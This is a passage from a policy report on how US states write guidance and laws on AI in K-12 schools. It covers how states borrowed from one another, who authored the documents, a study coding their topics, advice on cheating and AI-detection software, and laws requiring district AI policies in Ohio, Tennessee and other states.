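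The eight adoptions probably understate how much the states copied, because they leave out any state that copied without acknowledgment. They can also give the wrong impression of where an idea began. Memon and colleagues list North Dakota as building on North Carolina's plan for introducing AI in schools, but according to AI for Education's *State AI Guidance for K12 Schools*, both states' plans were based on AI for Education's own work. AI for Education advertises to schools and districts that it can help them write AI guidance, so it has a reason to claim the credit. If the claim is right, North Carolina was passing on an outside organisation's plan to North Dakota.

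The legal scholars Charles Tyler and Heather Gerken, whom Memon and colleagues cite, had already objected that Justice Brandeis's picture of states as laboratories leaves out the networks of nonprofits, advocacy groups and funders that carry policies from state to state. Memon and colleagues think the AI documents spread this way, and describe the states as interdependent. Researchers will learn little about the guidance by comparing two states that drew theirs from the same toolkit.

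### Who wrote the documents

Twenty-two of the 36 documents include credits. They name 565 people and give an employer for 491 of them. Of those 491, 43 percent worked for school districts or schools, 28 percent for state education departments, 8 percent for nonprofits and 5 percent for professional associations. Of the 22 states with credits, 21 cite a nonprofit, but only seven name one as a contributor.

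Fifteen states list teachers as contributors, 14 list administrators and five list students. No state lists a parent, although 83 percent of the documents address families or mention them as stakeholders. The contributor counts are minimums because 14 documents have no credits and others describe their writers only in general terms.

The 43 percent is limited evidence that districts shaped what the states wrote, because it is a share of people, and a few states with long lists of names can dominate it. At least 110 of the 565 people come from Colorado, where the task force included district leaders, teachers, students and business leaders. West Virginia, by contrast, started with officials from the state agency, who planned to consult superintendents, teachers and families after publication and use the answers to help decide what to do next. Readers also cannot tell from the credits whether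 someone drafted a chapter or attended two meetings.

### Tracing local influence in three states

Local practice could have reached a state document if district staff helped write it or if the writers used a district's own document. If a district and its state both borrowed from a national nonprofit, their texts will match even though neither affected the other, and this can easily be mistaken for local influence. Washington, North Carolina and Ohio differ in how well these routes can be told apart.

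Washington is the clearest case of district staff writing state guidance. OSPI's *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence in Schools* lists eight advisory group members, four of whom work for school districts: a teacher from Evergreen, a principal from Kelso, the superintendent of Yakima and Kris Hagel of Peninsula. A fifth is a student from the Bainbridge Island district. Memon, who was also in the group, coauthored the guidance, so at least some members did more than comment on it.

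Hagel had written Peninsula's statement of principles in July 2023, six months before the state published its guidance. The central idea of both documents is that people should stay in control of what AI does in a school. Peninsula's sample policy required students to list the prompts they had used, and in OSPI's *Washington Builds Partnerships for Human-Centered AI in Public Schools*, Hagel describes teachers who have students hand in their conversations with the AI. The state's group included someone from a district that had already tried such practices.

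This does not prove that Peninsula shaped the text. The state's principle, with its human at each end, is worded quite differently from Peninsula's comparison of AI to a GPS. Keeping people in charge was also a common idea by then, and the state's writers could have found it in the federal report of May 2023, which recommended it and which Hagel had used for Peninsula's statement. The safest conclusion is that a district official took part in writing the state's guidance and that its main principle agrees with what the official's district had already published. Establishing whether Peninsula influenced the text would require the group's drafts, or an account from its members of who proposed what.

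AI for Education reports that the state guidance in Washington, Minnesota and Arizona includes examples from local school districts. Being used as an example is a modest form of influence. It shows other districts that the state approves of what one district did, but the example need not have changed what the state recommends.

The borrowings that can be identified in North Carolina's guidance came from two sources outside the state, AI for Education's plan for introducing AI and Washington's material. North Carolina published shortly before Washington did in January 2024, so it must have added the Washington material in a later revision, unless the two agencies had been sharing drafts. The department updated its guidance 20 times, so it had plenty of opportunities to add the material. Districts in the state also had opportunities to suggest changes, and some of the uncredited passages may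 have come from them. But any claim of local influence would need evidence, since the recorded sources are from outside the state.

Ohio's record has the least information about who contributed. The state credits contributors only as groups, so nobody can check whether a particular district was represented. The sources are better documented. Ohio's first toolkit, from 2024, summarised 21 existing sets of guidelines, some for education and some for AI generally, and the current material adds Washington's model. Officials seem to have surveyed what others had published and built on it. That would be a sensible way to write a model policy for every district in a state, but it starts from national and out-of-state documents. If Ohio's own districts had much effect, it was probably through conversations that left no trace in the text.

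The 36 documents rarely cite district documents. Memon and colleagues found only 14 pairings of a state with a school district, compared with 898 pairings of states with other sources, and left the 14 out of their counts. The true number may be higher, because their program identified districts by their web addresses and would have missed a state that took a district's text without linking to it. Nobody has yet compared the state documents with a large collection of district policies the way Memon and colleagues compared them with TeachAI's toolkit.

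The early states probably borrowed little from districts because few districts had anything to copy. In the autumn of 2023, when Washington and North Carolina were writing, only 5 percent of districts had a policy on students' use of AI. A state official looking for text to adapt would have found Peninsula's and a handful of others. TeachAI's toolkit was free, national in scope and written to be copied, and a small agency could turn it into a state document within weeks. Districts had more experience than text, because teachers had been dealing with ChatGPT for a year, but a state could draw on that experience only by inviting them onto a committee. That may be why the state documents credit many district staff but rarely cite them in footnotes.

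Local influence could still spread widely this way. If Hagel and the other district members did shape Washington's principle, they also influenced the documents of North Carolina, Ohio, Wisconsin and Wyoming, which took material from Washington. An Ohio school board that consults its state's guidance may be reading something that a few teachers and administrators in Washington state helped develop. The board would have had no say in it and would receive it as advice from Ohio's own department.

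## What the state documents say in 2026

Almost every state document covers student privacy, cheating and biased software. Far fewer cover who will pay for AI or what it means for rural schools, and states that cover the same topic can give teachers quite different advice. Memon and colleagues made the fullest comparison of the content, tracing where the text came from and recording which topics each of the 36 documents covers.

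### How the researchers coded 1,539 pages

The researchers coded each document by answering a fixed list of questions about it, so that the documents could be compared in a table. Two of the researchers first read three documents, noted the themes they found and wrote 30 questions. Two questions cover the year and month of the latest version. The other 28 have yes-or-no answers, such as whether the document explicitly discusses deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video). The same two researchers then separately coded all 36 documents, giving 1,080 answers each, and agreed on 932 (86.3 percent).

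Two people who answered yes or no at random would also agree fairly often, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. On the yes-or-no questions kappa was 0.73, which researchers usually call substantial. The two coders settled their disagreements by discussion.

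The two coders then gave their list of questions to Claude Sonnet 5, a language model made by Anthropic, as a further check. Its answers differed from theirs in 145 cases. After going back to the documents, they decided that the model was right in 60 of these and wrong in 85. They had therefore settled on a wrong answer in about one of every 18 cells, and the final table may still contain undetected mistakes.

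A single sentence can be enough for a document to count as discussing a topic. In one of the 60 corrections, both coders had marked Delaware as not discussing deepfakes, but the answer was changed to yes after the model flagged a sentence on bullying about students who use AI to "manipulate media in order to impersonate others".

### Where the documents agree and where they part

| Topic or intended reader | Share of the 36 documents |
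|---|---|
| Data privacy | 97% |
| Academic integrity (cheating, plagiarism, crediting sources) | 97% |
| Algorithmic bias (software that treats some groups unfairly) | 97% |
| Training for teachers | 92% |
| Preparing students for work | 86% |
| Equal access to technology | 86% |
| Judging the companies that sell AI tools | 83% |
| Students with disabilities | 75% |
| Deepfakes | 50% |
| Funding | 47% |
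| Rural or underserved districts | 42% |
| AI companions (chatbots that people use as friends) | 22% |
| Advice written directly to students | 22% |
| Tribal or Indigenous communities | 14% |

Each of the first three rows includes every document except New Jersey's, which is three pages of definitions and links. Memon and colleagues suggest that states converge on topics where they have a law to point to. This fits privacy well, because an agency can simply cite the federal statutes. It fits other topics less well. No federal law covers cheating on homework, but 35 documents discuss it. Disability law binds schools as firmly as privacy law does, yet nine documents don't mention students with disabilities.

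The 47 percent for funding is a generous count because it includes any document that mentions funding, budgets or the resources AI would require. Government Technology reported that funding "remains almost entirely absent from state guidance", and both can be true. Rhode Island's document is counted, for example, and it advises districts to write a maximum price into their AI contracts because prices keep changing. That advice is sensible but gives districts no money.

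Nearly all the documents address administrators (97 percent) and teachers (94 percent), but only eight address students directly. That count probably understates how many states have guidance for students. Hawaii is not among the eight because the researchers coded a two-page document from May 2024, but its education department published separate guidance for students in January 2025. Other states may also keep their advice to students in a separate document.

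### Need, money and party

If states wrote with their own students in mind, a state with many English learners should be more likely to discuss them. Memon and colleagues tested this and similar expectations about money and politics. They used the Mann-Whitney U test, which ranks the states on a characteristic, such as spending per pupil, and checks whether states whose documents cover a topic tend to rank higher or lower than the rest. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the topic and the characteristic were unrelated. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

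| Topic in the document | Characteristic of the state | Median, topic covered | Median, topic not covered | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rural or underserved districts | Rural share of population | 16.6% | 28.1% | .18 |
| English learners | Share of students learning English | 9.4% | 7.3% | .35 |
| Students with disabilities | Share served under disability law | 15.2% | 16.6% | .83 |
| Tribal communities | Share of Native students | 10.3% | 0.4% | .001 |
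| Equal access | Households with broadband | 91.8% | 91.2% | .52 |
| Equal access | Students eligible for free or cheaper lunch | 48.6% | 54.6% | .87 |
| Teacher training | Spending per pupil | $17,181 | $13,622 | .48 |
| Funding | Spending per pupil | $17,785 | $17,102 | .61 |
| Preparing students for work | Spending per pupil | $17,100 | $20,521 | .09 |

Only the row on tribal communities passes. The five documents that discuss them come from Montana, New Mexico, Oklahoma, Oregon and Wisconsin. Even here the fit is loose, since the researchers marked Alaska's document as not discussing them, though Native students make up a larger share of students there than in any other state.

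For politics, they used the share of legislative seats that Democrats hold and ran seven more tests, none of which reached significance. The closest (p = .051) was on whether a state's guidance mentions rural or underserved districts. The median legislature was 62.5 percent Democratic in states that mention such districts and 38.1 percent in states that don't. The question's wording may explain this gap, because "underserved" also covers poor city districts. That would also explain why the states marked yes in the table's first row are less rural than the others.

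Sixteen tests would produce about one result below 0.05 by chance. The finding on tribal communities remains significant after a standard correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests and lowers the threshold to about 0.003.

The fifteen null results are harder to interpret, partly because some of the comparisons were between groups of very unequal size. For example, thirty-three documents cover teacher training, and only those from Indiana, New Jersey and Utah don't. New Jersey is among the states that spend the most per pupil, and Utah is among those that spend the least. Median spending in the two groups differs by more than $3,500 in the direction the researchers expected, but three states this different can't establish a pattern or rule one out.

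The evenly split comparisons are more informative. Eighteen documents mention English learners and eighteen don't, and the two groups of states have almost the same median share of Democratic legislators (49.8 and 48.0 percent). A large partisan difference on that topic would probably have shown up. But with two groups of eighteen, a test like this reliably detects only gaps of about one standard deviation or more, enough to put the average state in one group above roughly five-sixths of the other. It could easily miss a moderate effect of party or wealth. More data won't come soon, because the 36 documents were nearly all that existed.

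The tests cover only states that have published guidance, so they can't explain why others haven't. They also measure only whether a document mentions a topic, so a rich state and a poor one could give opposite advice on funding without affecting the result.

A document's date seems to predict its content better than the state's politics or budget does. Nine of the 36 documents have a latest version from 2026. Six of those nine discuss AI companions, compared with two of the other 27, some of which are undated. Eight of the nine discuss deepfakes, compared with ten of the other 27. Both topics became pressing only recently, and agencies that revised their documents this year had a chance to add them. State legislation seems to have mattered less. Five of the eight states whose documents discuss companions have no law on them, and many states with such laws don't mention companions in their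 school guidance.

### Cheating, and which tools to buy

Hawaii's two pages of guidance and Illinois's 408 are both rated "yes" for covering ten of the same topics, including teacher training, redesigning assessments and buying AI tools. Ohio's 105 pages are rated "no" on equal access, while Hawaii's are rated "yes." These ratings don't measure how much help the documents offer, so readers also need evaluations of their depth.

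Two studies published in the journal *Educational Policy* in 2026 examined state guidance on AI. Qurrat ul Ain Rasheed wrote *Policy Landscape of Artificial Intelligence in K-12 Education*, and Jacqueline McCune and colleagues wrote *The Fragile Edge of Innovation*, which sorts the guidance by capacity, access, participation and experience. According to Memon and colleagues, both studies found that states present AI mainly as a risk to limit and much less as a tool to bring into lessons. Rasheed also found that the guidance consistently covers ethics and privacy but pays little attention to equity or to building schools' capacity.

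That last finding is mostly consistent with the table, where 86 percent of documents mention equal access and 92 percent mention training, because a document can mention a topic but give it little attention. Memon and colleagues complain that the documents recommend training without explaining who should run it, who should attend or how it would fit into a teacher's timetable.

The disagreement over tone is more real. Rasheed and McCune and colleagues found caution, while Memon and colleagues found urgency. Maine's document, for example, tells educators that they "must embrace AI in the classroom". But Memon and colleagues didn't code attitudes, so their evidence for urgency is a set of quotations. The most likely explanation is that many documents contain both caution and urgency, with warnings in the privacy chapters and enthusiasm in the introduction.

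The reviewers agree that states offer little guidance on cheating. Altavena, who reviewed the documents for Chalkbeat (2026), found that they often cover academic integrity in a page or a few paragraphs and spend more space on AI literacy and saving teachers' time. Paige Wyatt, a former high-school English teacher, told Altavena that she had heard plenty from administrators about using AI for lesson plans but got no help with catching students who copied from Google's AI summaries. She paid for detection software herself. California's document lists questions for districts to consider when they write their own integrity policies.

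In *What States Get Wrong In Their AI Education Guidance*, Boser and Hensley (2026) of the Learning Agency, an education policy and innovation group, also argue that states should require districts to define and ban cheating with AI. They praise Utah, whose text forbids students to submit AI-generated work as their own, and Delaware, which suggests assignments that need "personal context, original arguments, or original data collection". Utah's text contains the same phrase, probably because both states took it from a shared template.

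Boser and Hensley also criticise some advice as impractical, such as North Carolina's suggestion that students share a link to their chatbot conversation so that the teacher can see how they worked. They object that this would give teachers much more to read, and that such close scrutiny would not prepare students to use AI responsibly after they leave school. Some teachers in Peninsula, Washington, already ask for these conversations, so at least some find the extra reading worthwhile.

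Justin Reich, a professor at MIT, told Chalkbeat that the advice is thin because there is little evidence on which policies reduce cheating, and "we're just making stuff up". He is probably right that little is known about what works, but a state can decide what counts as cheating without a study. Whether a student may use AI to outline an essay or correct its grammar is a choice about what the assignment is for. Chalkbeat found that some states have acceptable-use policies that settle some of these questions but not all.

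The lack of evidence is a bigger problem for the Learning Agency's main proposal, which is about choosing tools. Most states tell districts to examine AI products carefully but leave the work to them. Alaska recommends "a robust vetting process", while Louisiana and North Carolina list products and add that they don't endorse them. Georgia links to a catalogue of vetted apps, but the vetting covers security and privacy, not whether students learn more. Boser and Hensley want each state to test products and publish recommendations, as the review site Wirecutter does for household goods. Their precedent is Louisiana, which already sorts textbooks and other teaching materials into three quality tiers for its districts.

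One state office could check a product's privacy terms more cheaply than hundreds of districts each doing it alone. But before the state could recommend products because they improve learning, somebody would have to run the trials. Memon and colleagues similarly ask states to explain how AI tools have had a positive effect, which raises the same difficulty. They also point out a drawback of very specific guidance that Boser and Hensley don't address. Besides going out of date, as some state officials feared, it can burden districts that are already stretched, while general guidance leaves them room to adapt it.

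### One essay in three states

Suppose a high-school teacher suspects a chatbot wrote part of a student's essay, but the student says it only helped with the outline. The teacher wants to know whether that was allowed and what to do next.

In Washington, the first answer depends on what the teacher told the class beforehand. OSPI's *Ethical Considerations for AI* (2024) recommends that teachers or whole schools adopt a five-level scale and tell students which level applies to each assignment. Level 1 bans AI, so the outline breaks the rule. Level 2 allows AI to suggest ideas, provided the student writes the essay and cites the help. At Level 3, AI may help with early drafts, which the student must revise significantly. Level 4 lets students include AI-generated passages they have edited, and Level 5 allows extensive use if the student explains why. An outline is probably fine from Level 2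 upwards, as long as the student disclosed it.

Washington OSPI strongly advises teachers not to run a student's essay through detection software, citing research from Vanderbilt and Stanford that found such tools less accurate than advertised and biased against non-native English speakers. It suggests comparing the essay with the student's earlier writing, then having a conversation in which the student can explain and both can come to understand how the student used AI. The document sets no penalty. OSPI's main guidance (2024) separately covers when using AI could count as plagiarism. A teacher who never announced what level of AI use was allowed has much less basis for judging how the student used it.

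Hawaii's rule is simpler and stricter. The Hawaii State Department of Education's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Student Use* (2025) requires students to get their teacher's approval before using AI for schoolwork, have a signed technology form, use a program the school has approved, and declare any use. If this student didn't ask, using AI for the outline broke the rules, even if every sentence in the essay is the student's own. The department defines plagiarism as using AI "to generate answers or complete assignments without proper citation", which may or may not include an undeclared outline. Misuse can lead to disciplinary action. The document is for students and doesn't advise teachers on how to establish what happened.

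The Illinois State Board of Education's *Artificial Intelligence Guidance* (2026) opens with a long list of questions and answers. Question 39, the closest to the teacher's problem, covers accountability when staff and students use AI. According to the answer, expectations should come from district policies, training and lessons in digital literacy. Schools should handle misuse through "established routines for discovery, escalation, remediation, retraining, and review" rather than improvise. Another answer adds that adults must set the conditions for using AI because students are minors. The guidance then refers readers to its chapter on district policy and to templates that school boards can adapt. The state board plans to publish more guidance and training over the school year, according to Seminera (2026).

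The three states differ in who decides how AI is used. Hawaii forbids AI until the teacher approves it. Washington expects the teacher to choose a level for each assignment, and it tells district leaders to provide options so that classrooms don't ban "the appropriate use of new technology". In Illinois, the opening answers mostly direct teachers to their district, which helps only if the district has a policy.

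None of this advice would have given Wyatt the method she wanted for catching cheaters. Washington's comes closest, but comparing essays with earlier samples takes time and works only if the teacher has samples the student definitely wrote alone.

### When two states both get a yes

Memon and colleagues give all three states a yes for academic integrity, but they acknowledge that their coding doesn't capture a document's depth or its attitude to a topic. For example, they asked whether a document mentions preparing students for work, AI's impact on jobs or the need for new skills, so a document warning that AI will destroy jobs and one promising that AI will create them would both get a yes.

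Advice on detection software can differ in the same way. Washington advises teachers not to use it at all. Chalkbeat found that more than a third of states urge schools not to rely on it alone, which would still let teachers treat a detector's result as one piece of evidence. States also differ on whether chatbots change the meaning of plagiarism. Bree Dusseault of CRPE told Marketplace (2024) that West Virginia wanted schools to keep applying their existing policies on cheating, while North Carolina had a section on "rethinking plagiarism" and proposed marking assignments red, yellow or green to show how much AI students could use. GBH (2025) found Massachusetts moving from prohibition towards disclosure, with a suggestion that students include an "AI Used" section in their papers.

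A researcher who used the table to record what each state's schools were exposed to would therefore group Washington with a state that objects only to relying on a detector alone. But a teacher who followed Washington's advice would stop using a detector, while one who followed the other state's advice might keep using one. To capture this difference, the researcher would have to code the position each state takes. Chalkbeat's count is closer to this, but it may still combine the two positions.

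## From advice to legal duties, 2024 to 2026

Washington's AI guidance, including its advice on detection software, is not legally binding on teachers or districts. At least seven state legislatures have gone further and required districts to adopt AI policies. Tennessee did so in March 2024, Arkansas and Ohio in 2025, and Idaho, Maryland, Oklahoma and Virginia in 2026. The requirements differ greatly. An Ohio district can comply by adopting the state's model policy unchanged, while an Oklahoma district must also make sure that AI is never the main basis for a student's grade.

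### Whom a law binds, to do what, and what happens otherwise

How much force a rule has depends on whom it binds, what they must do, and what happens if they don't. A law can bind the state agency, the districts or both. It can require a district to have a policy, to report that policy to the state, to include certain things in it, or to run its classrooms in a certain way. If a district doesn't comply, the law may cut its funding, impose a policy that the state has written, let parents sue, or provide for no consequence.

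The table below applies these questions to nine states. The entries for Tennessee, Ohio and Illinois follow the wording of the statutes. Those for Idaho, Maryland, Oklahoma and Virginia follow summaries in FutureEd's *Legislative Tracker* (2026), a list of bills on AI in teaching. The Idaho and Virginia entries also follow *AI in K-12 Education* (Ortiz, 2026), a brief for New Mexico's legislature. Neither source mentions a penalty for districts in these four states, but short summaries could easily leave one out.

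| State and year of the law | Who must act | What they must do | If a district does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2024 | State education department | Convene a working group; write guidance and a model policy | No breach, because districts have no duty |
| Illinois, 2025 | State Board of Education | Publish guidance on nine matters by 1 July 2026 | No breach, because districts have no duty |
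| Tennessee, 2024 | Every school board and charter school | Adopt a policy on AI in teaching and assignments; send it to the state every July with a plan for enforcing it | Breach, but no penalty for school boards |
| Arkansas, 2025 | All public bodies, including school districts | Adopt a policy defining authorised uses of AI; leave final decisions to a human employee | Breach; no penalty reported |
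| Ohio, 2025 | State department; every district, charter school and STEM school | Department writes a model policy; districts and schools adopt any AI policy by 1 July 2026 | Breach, but no penalty |
| Idaho, 2026 | State agency; districts | State writes a framework; districts adopt policies aligned with it | Breach; no penalty reported |
| Maryland, 2026 | State department; districts | State writes and updates guidance; districts adopt aligned policies and appoint an AI coordinator | Breach; no penalty reported |
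| Oklahoma, 2026 | Districts | Adopt a written policy with required contents before the 2027–28 school year; limit AI's role in decisions about students | Breach; no penalty reported |
| Virginia, 2026 | State department; districts | State publishes guidance; districts adopt policies consistent with it | Breach; no penalty reported |

Penalties are rare, so the laws differ mainly in what they require, which makes them hard to rank from weak to strong. Tennessee makes boards submit their policies every year but prescribes little of the content, while Idaho prescribes more of the content but apparently doesn't require a yearly report. Which law is stricter depends on whether a board is more likely to neglect its policy or to write a poor one.

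School boards are public bodies with lawyers, so most of them probably meet a clear statutory deadline even when there is no penalty for missing it. A court could also, in principle, order a board to comply. But a state that collects no information on compliance may never find out which boards ignored the law.

The scale covers only laws about AI policies, but a state can require schools to use AI without such a law. New Mexico's AI guidance is voluntary, and Ortiz writes that it is unclear whether schools use it. Since the 2025–26 school year, however, the state has required all pupils from kindergarten to second grade to take a reading test at least three times a year on Amira ISIP, a program that listens to children read aloud and scores them with AI. The education department set out this requirement in a memo on testing.

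### Tennessee acted before Ohio

Tennessee required schools to adopt AI policies before Ohio did, though several accounts describe Ohio's law as the first of its kind. The law firm KJK made that claim in *Ohio's July 1, 2026 School AI Policy Deadline* (2026), as did the Dayton television station WHIO in *Ohio becomes first state to require AI policies in public schools* (2026). Tennessee's Senate Bill 1711 took effect on 11 March 2024, more than a year before Ohio's legislature acted. It requires every school board and charter school to adopt an AI policy, according to the text in the AGORA database of AI laws, *Tennessee SB 1711 (Use of AI Technology by Students)* (2024). Arkansas also passed its law before Ohio did, in the spring of 2025. Axios' *Ohio schools must set AI policies by mid-2026* (2025) more carefully called Ohio "one of the first states" to take this step.

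KJK's claim that Ohio was the first state to convert AI guidance "from a suggestion into a statutory duty" may be true in a narrower sense. The education departments of Tennessee and Arkansas had published no AI guidance for schools, so Ohio seems to be the first state that published advice and then made a policy compulsory.

Arkansas's law is also a different kind of mandate, because a school district could probably satisfy it with rules for its own staff that don't mention homework. The April 2025 text of the Arkansas General Assembly's *HB1958* (2025) places the AI policy next to policies on cybersecurity and the use of government technology. According to the law firm Mitchell Williams, the final act requires every public body to have a policy on authorised uses of AI and to have a human employee make the final decisions.

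Tennessee's act requires each board's policy to cover how students, teachers and staff use AI "for instructional and assignment purposes", so rules for the district office alone would not be enough. Unlike Ohio's boards, which have no reporting duty, Tennessee's must report to the state education department by 1 July each year, enclosing the policy and describing how they will enforce it in the coming school year.

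Ohio gave its districts more help and more time than Tennessee did. Ohio's boards had six months to consider the state's model policy. Tennessee's act required no state model, and most boards use their association's model. They had less than four months from when the law took effect until their first report was due. In mid-June 2024 several districts were still finalising their policies, according to Tennessee Firefly's *AI policies are still a work in progress* (2024). Tennessee Firefly's *Metro Nashville Public Schools approves new AI policy guidelines* (2024) reports that Nashville's board voted on 23 July, in time for the new school year but three weeks after the reporting date.

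Tennessee's legislators had considered noncompliance, because the same act is stricter with universities. A university board that failed to adopt and submit a policy by 1 July 2025 had to appear before a legislative committee within sixty days and report on its failure. School boards face no similar requirement, perhaps because the state has so many more of them.

The yearly report may be the most useful part of Tennessee's law for researchers. If boards have complied, the department now holds three rounds of policies from every district in the state, along with each board's account of how it planned to enforce them, a record that Ohio's law does not create.

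### Ohio, from toolkit to deadline

In February 2024 Jon Husted, then Ohio's lieutenant governor, announced an AI toolkit for schools that InnovateOhio, a state office, had produced with the nonprofit aiEDU. He then convened a coalition of educators, businesses, nonprofits and officials, which published a strategy in November 2024. According to the Ohio Department of Education and Workforce's *AI Model Policy for Ohio Districts and Schools*, the coalition recommended that districts form an AI workgroup, adopt a policy on AI and train their staff.

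In 2025 the legislature turned one of these recommendations into law. House Bill 96, the state's two-year budget, required every district to adopt a policy but did not require a workgroup or any training. The statute included nothing from the coalition's list of what a local policy should contain, which covered privacy standards, permitted uses and a process for evaluating companies' products.

Andrew Brenner, who chairs the state Senate's education committee, told the Dayton Daily News that it was time for schools to decide how they were going to use AI. The law only requires them to decide. The legislature was more specific about phones. In the same budget, as KJK points out, it ordered every district to prohibit students' phones during the school day by 1 January 2026, with exceptions for students who need a device because of a disability or a health condition.

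### What the model policy settles

*AI in Education* (2025), from the Ohio Department of Education and Workforce, includes a model policy with blanks for the district's name. Under the policy, teachers tell students in syllabuses and assignment instructions when they may use AI. Students may use it for brainstorming or feedback, but "AI-generated work must not replace student work". Nobody may use a tool that the district has not approved, and no assignment may require a tool that the district cannot provide. The district also sets up a workgroup that includes teachers, board members, students and local businesses, so a board that adopts the text unchanged still follows the coalition's first recommendation.

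The department took the policy's definition of an "AI tool" from a sample policy by the Ohio School Boards Association, which represents the districts' boards and drafts policies for them to use. This is one of the few visible signs of local government in Ohio's state documents, but a small one, because the association's staff wrote the sample and it may not reflect what any district was doing.

The model policy leaves many questions to the districts. On cheating, for example, it advises each district to specify its own procedures for investigating suspected misuse. KJK notes that Ohio's scale of permitted student use, which the state adapted from Washington's, is in a separate teaching resource, so a board that adopts the model policy word for word does not adopt the scale. Whether a student may use a chatbot to outline an essay then still depends on what the teacher wrote in the assignment.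 Chris Woolard, a senior official at the department, expects to revise the model policy as the technology changes, according to Government Technology's *Ohio's School AI Policy Expected to Evolve With Technology*.

KJK argues that a district that adopts the model policy is compliant but still not safe. The firm advises organisations on AI policies, so it has an interest in finding gaps, but the gaps it describes are real. The model policy does not mention detection software, which wrongly flagged an average of 61.3 percent of essays by non-native English speakers as AI-written in a Stanford-led study that KJK cites. The study tested detectors from 2023, and later ones may do better, but a district that punishes students based on a detector's score still needs a rule about how much the score counts.

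The other large gap concerns students with disabilities, who already have strong legal protection. In *William A. v. Clarksville-Montgomery County School System* (2025), a federal appeals court considered the case of a dyslexic student in Tennessee who had graduated with a 3.4 grade point average. To write a paper, he dictated a topic into speech-to-text software, pasted the result into a program like ChatGPT to generate the text, and corrected it with Grammarly. The court examined these tools along with other accommodations. It held that the district had denied him the appropriate education that federal law guarantees, because the accommodations masked his inability to read instead of teaching him to read.

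The decision also binds federal courts in Ohio. An Ohio district could adopt the state's model policy on time and still lose a case like this one, brought by a family rather than the state. The model policy puts special education staff on the workgroup and suggests reviewing related policies, but it does not help a teacher tell whether AI is building a student's skill or hiding the lack of one.

### What Ohio's districts did

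Some districts had AI policies well before they needed them. After the budget passed, the Dayton Daily News reviewed local school boards' policies and found that many didn't cover AI, but eight did, including Northmont's. Kenna Haycox of the school boards association saw "no real trend" in which districts adopted one. Dayton's own district had no AI policy, though it had just authorised the purchase of AI tools for a new school.

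Chad Wyen, superintendent of the Mad River district next to Dayton, told WHIO that by August 2026 the district had worked on its rules for about three years. That would mean it started in 2023, before the state's toolkit existed. In three sessions with the county's educational service centre, its staff wrote a "playbook" that lists approved tools and appropriate and inappropriate uses.

The board of Columbus City Schools, the state's largest district, adopted its policy on 31 March 2026 after almost a year of work, so the district began before the budget became law, at about the time legislators were debating it. WOSU's *Columbus City Schools to consider new AI policy giving teachers discretion* (2026) describes a policy under which each teacher decides whether students may use AI on an assignment. The district also made Microsoft Copilot its main AI service and has no agreement that would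 let staff put student data into the consumer version of ChatGPT, according to KJK.

Columbus started early but still used the state's wording. As WOSU describes it, the district's policy follows the state model almost exactly in stating that people should be at the core of every AI-related decision and that AI cannot substitute for student effort. The section on cheating is also close to the model. The model advises districts to specify procedures for investigating suspected misuse, and Columbus's policy promises, in nearly the same words, that the district will specify them. That sentence does not include the procedures, though they may exist in another document.

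Cleveland's board voted unanimously for its policy on 23 June, eight days before the deadline. Signal Cleveland reported that entire sections match the state's language. The policy also requires the district's IT department to approve any AI tool, and the district blocks unapproved ones on its network. Amara Owens, who was about to enter tenth grade in the district, could not tell from the policy whether the district would bring AI into classrooms or only allow teachers to use it if they wished. Victor Lee, a Stanford researcher who studies AI in schools, thought the state's sample covered some of the main issues but wanted a clearer definition of "AI literacy" for students and for staff.

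Hilliard City Schools, in the suburbs of Columbus, kept the state model's paragraph on privacy but added a reference to Ohio's student data privacy agreement and a requirement that staff and students sign the district's acceptable use policy. It also changed the statement that AI systems "must be vetted" to say that they "are vetted".

On 28 September, nearly three months after the deadline, Haq (2026) reported for WOSU in *How are central Ohio school districts implementing the state's AI policy requirement?* that each district was implementing the requirement in its own way. The state does not appear to have published how many districts met the deadline. The Dayton Daily News reported that the legislature had also told the department to collect data on how districts use AI, but the section of the Ohio Revised Code on AI policies does not include this duty, which may be elsewhere in the budget.

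These cases are too few to measure what the mandate did, and reporters probably chose them because something had happened there. They suggest that the deadline and the state's model policy had separate effects. The deadline probably mattered little in Mad River but may explain the timing in Cleveland. The model policy affected the text even in Columbus, which was well into its own work when the state published it. Ohio could have influenced the text of district policies without a mandate, by publishing a good draft.

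### The 2026 laws and the content of policies

Ohio's law lets boards write whatever policy they like. In Idaho, Maryland and Virginia, the state agency writes a framework or guidance, and districts must adopt policies that match it. Some reporters mistakenly believed Ohio had imposed the same requirement.

The condition turns guidance that nobody has to follow into a standard for judging a district's policy. An agency can then change districts' duties by revising its guidance, without a vote in the legislature. Maryland's law requires the agency to update its guidance regularly, which should keep it current but may create more work for school boards. KJK points out that amending a board policy in Ohio takes the same formal vote in open session as adopting one. Boards elsewhere probably face a similar requirement.

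How strictly states will interpret "aligned" is still uncertain. It would be hard to show that a policy conflicts with advice like California's on academic integrity, which is a list of questions. A state that wants alignment to have an effect will have to write more definite guidance than most states have so far.

These laws also do more than require a policy. Maryland funds training that prepares some staff to teach their colleagues, and supports the evaluation and certification of AI tools, which the Learning Agency's researchers wanted states to take over from districts. Virginia funds a pilot programme and requires its education department to gather information on how schools use AI. Idaho forbids schools from replacing teachers with AI and allows the state agency to keep a list of approved tools. Ortiz considers Idaho's law probably the most comprehensive that any state has enacted.

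Oklahoma's statute requires every district's policy to cover approved and prohibited uses, data protection, openness with families and periodic review. The law also prohibits making AI the primary basis for grading, discipline, placement and other high-stakes decisions, and it lets parents opt their children out of AI tools without academic penalty. Besides adopting a policy, a district therefore has to look at how its teachers grade and whether the software it has bought makes decisions on its own.

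The rule that Florida's State Board of Education adopted in September 2026 is stricter on parental consent than Oklahoma's. Parents must opt in before students interact directly with AI teaching tools (Saunders, 2026, *Florida adopts classroom AI rules requiring parental permission*). If a parent never responds, the student can use an AI tutor in Oklahoma but not in Florida. Since many parents do not return forms, this difference may affect more students than the rest of either rule.

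More mandates may follow. A June 2026 version of the North Carolina General Assembly's *Social Media & AI Safety* (2025) bill would require the state's education department to adopt a model AI policy and local school bodies to adopt their own. North Carolina was among the first states to publish guidance, so the bill would move it from advice to legal duty, as happened in Ohio.

### Two bills with consequences for districts

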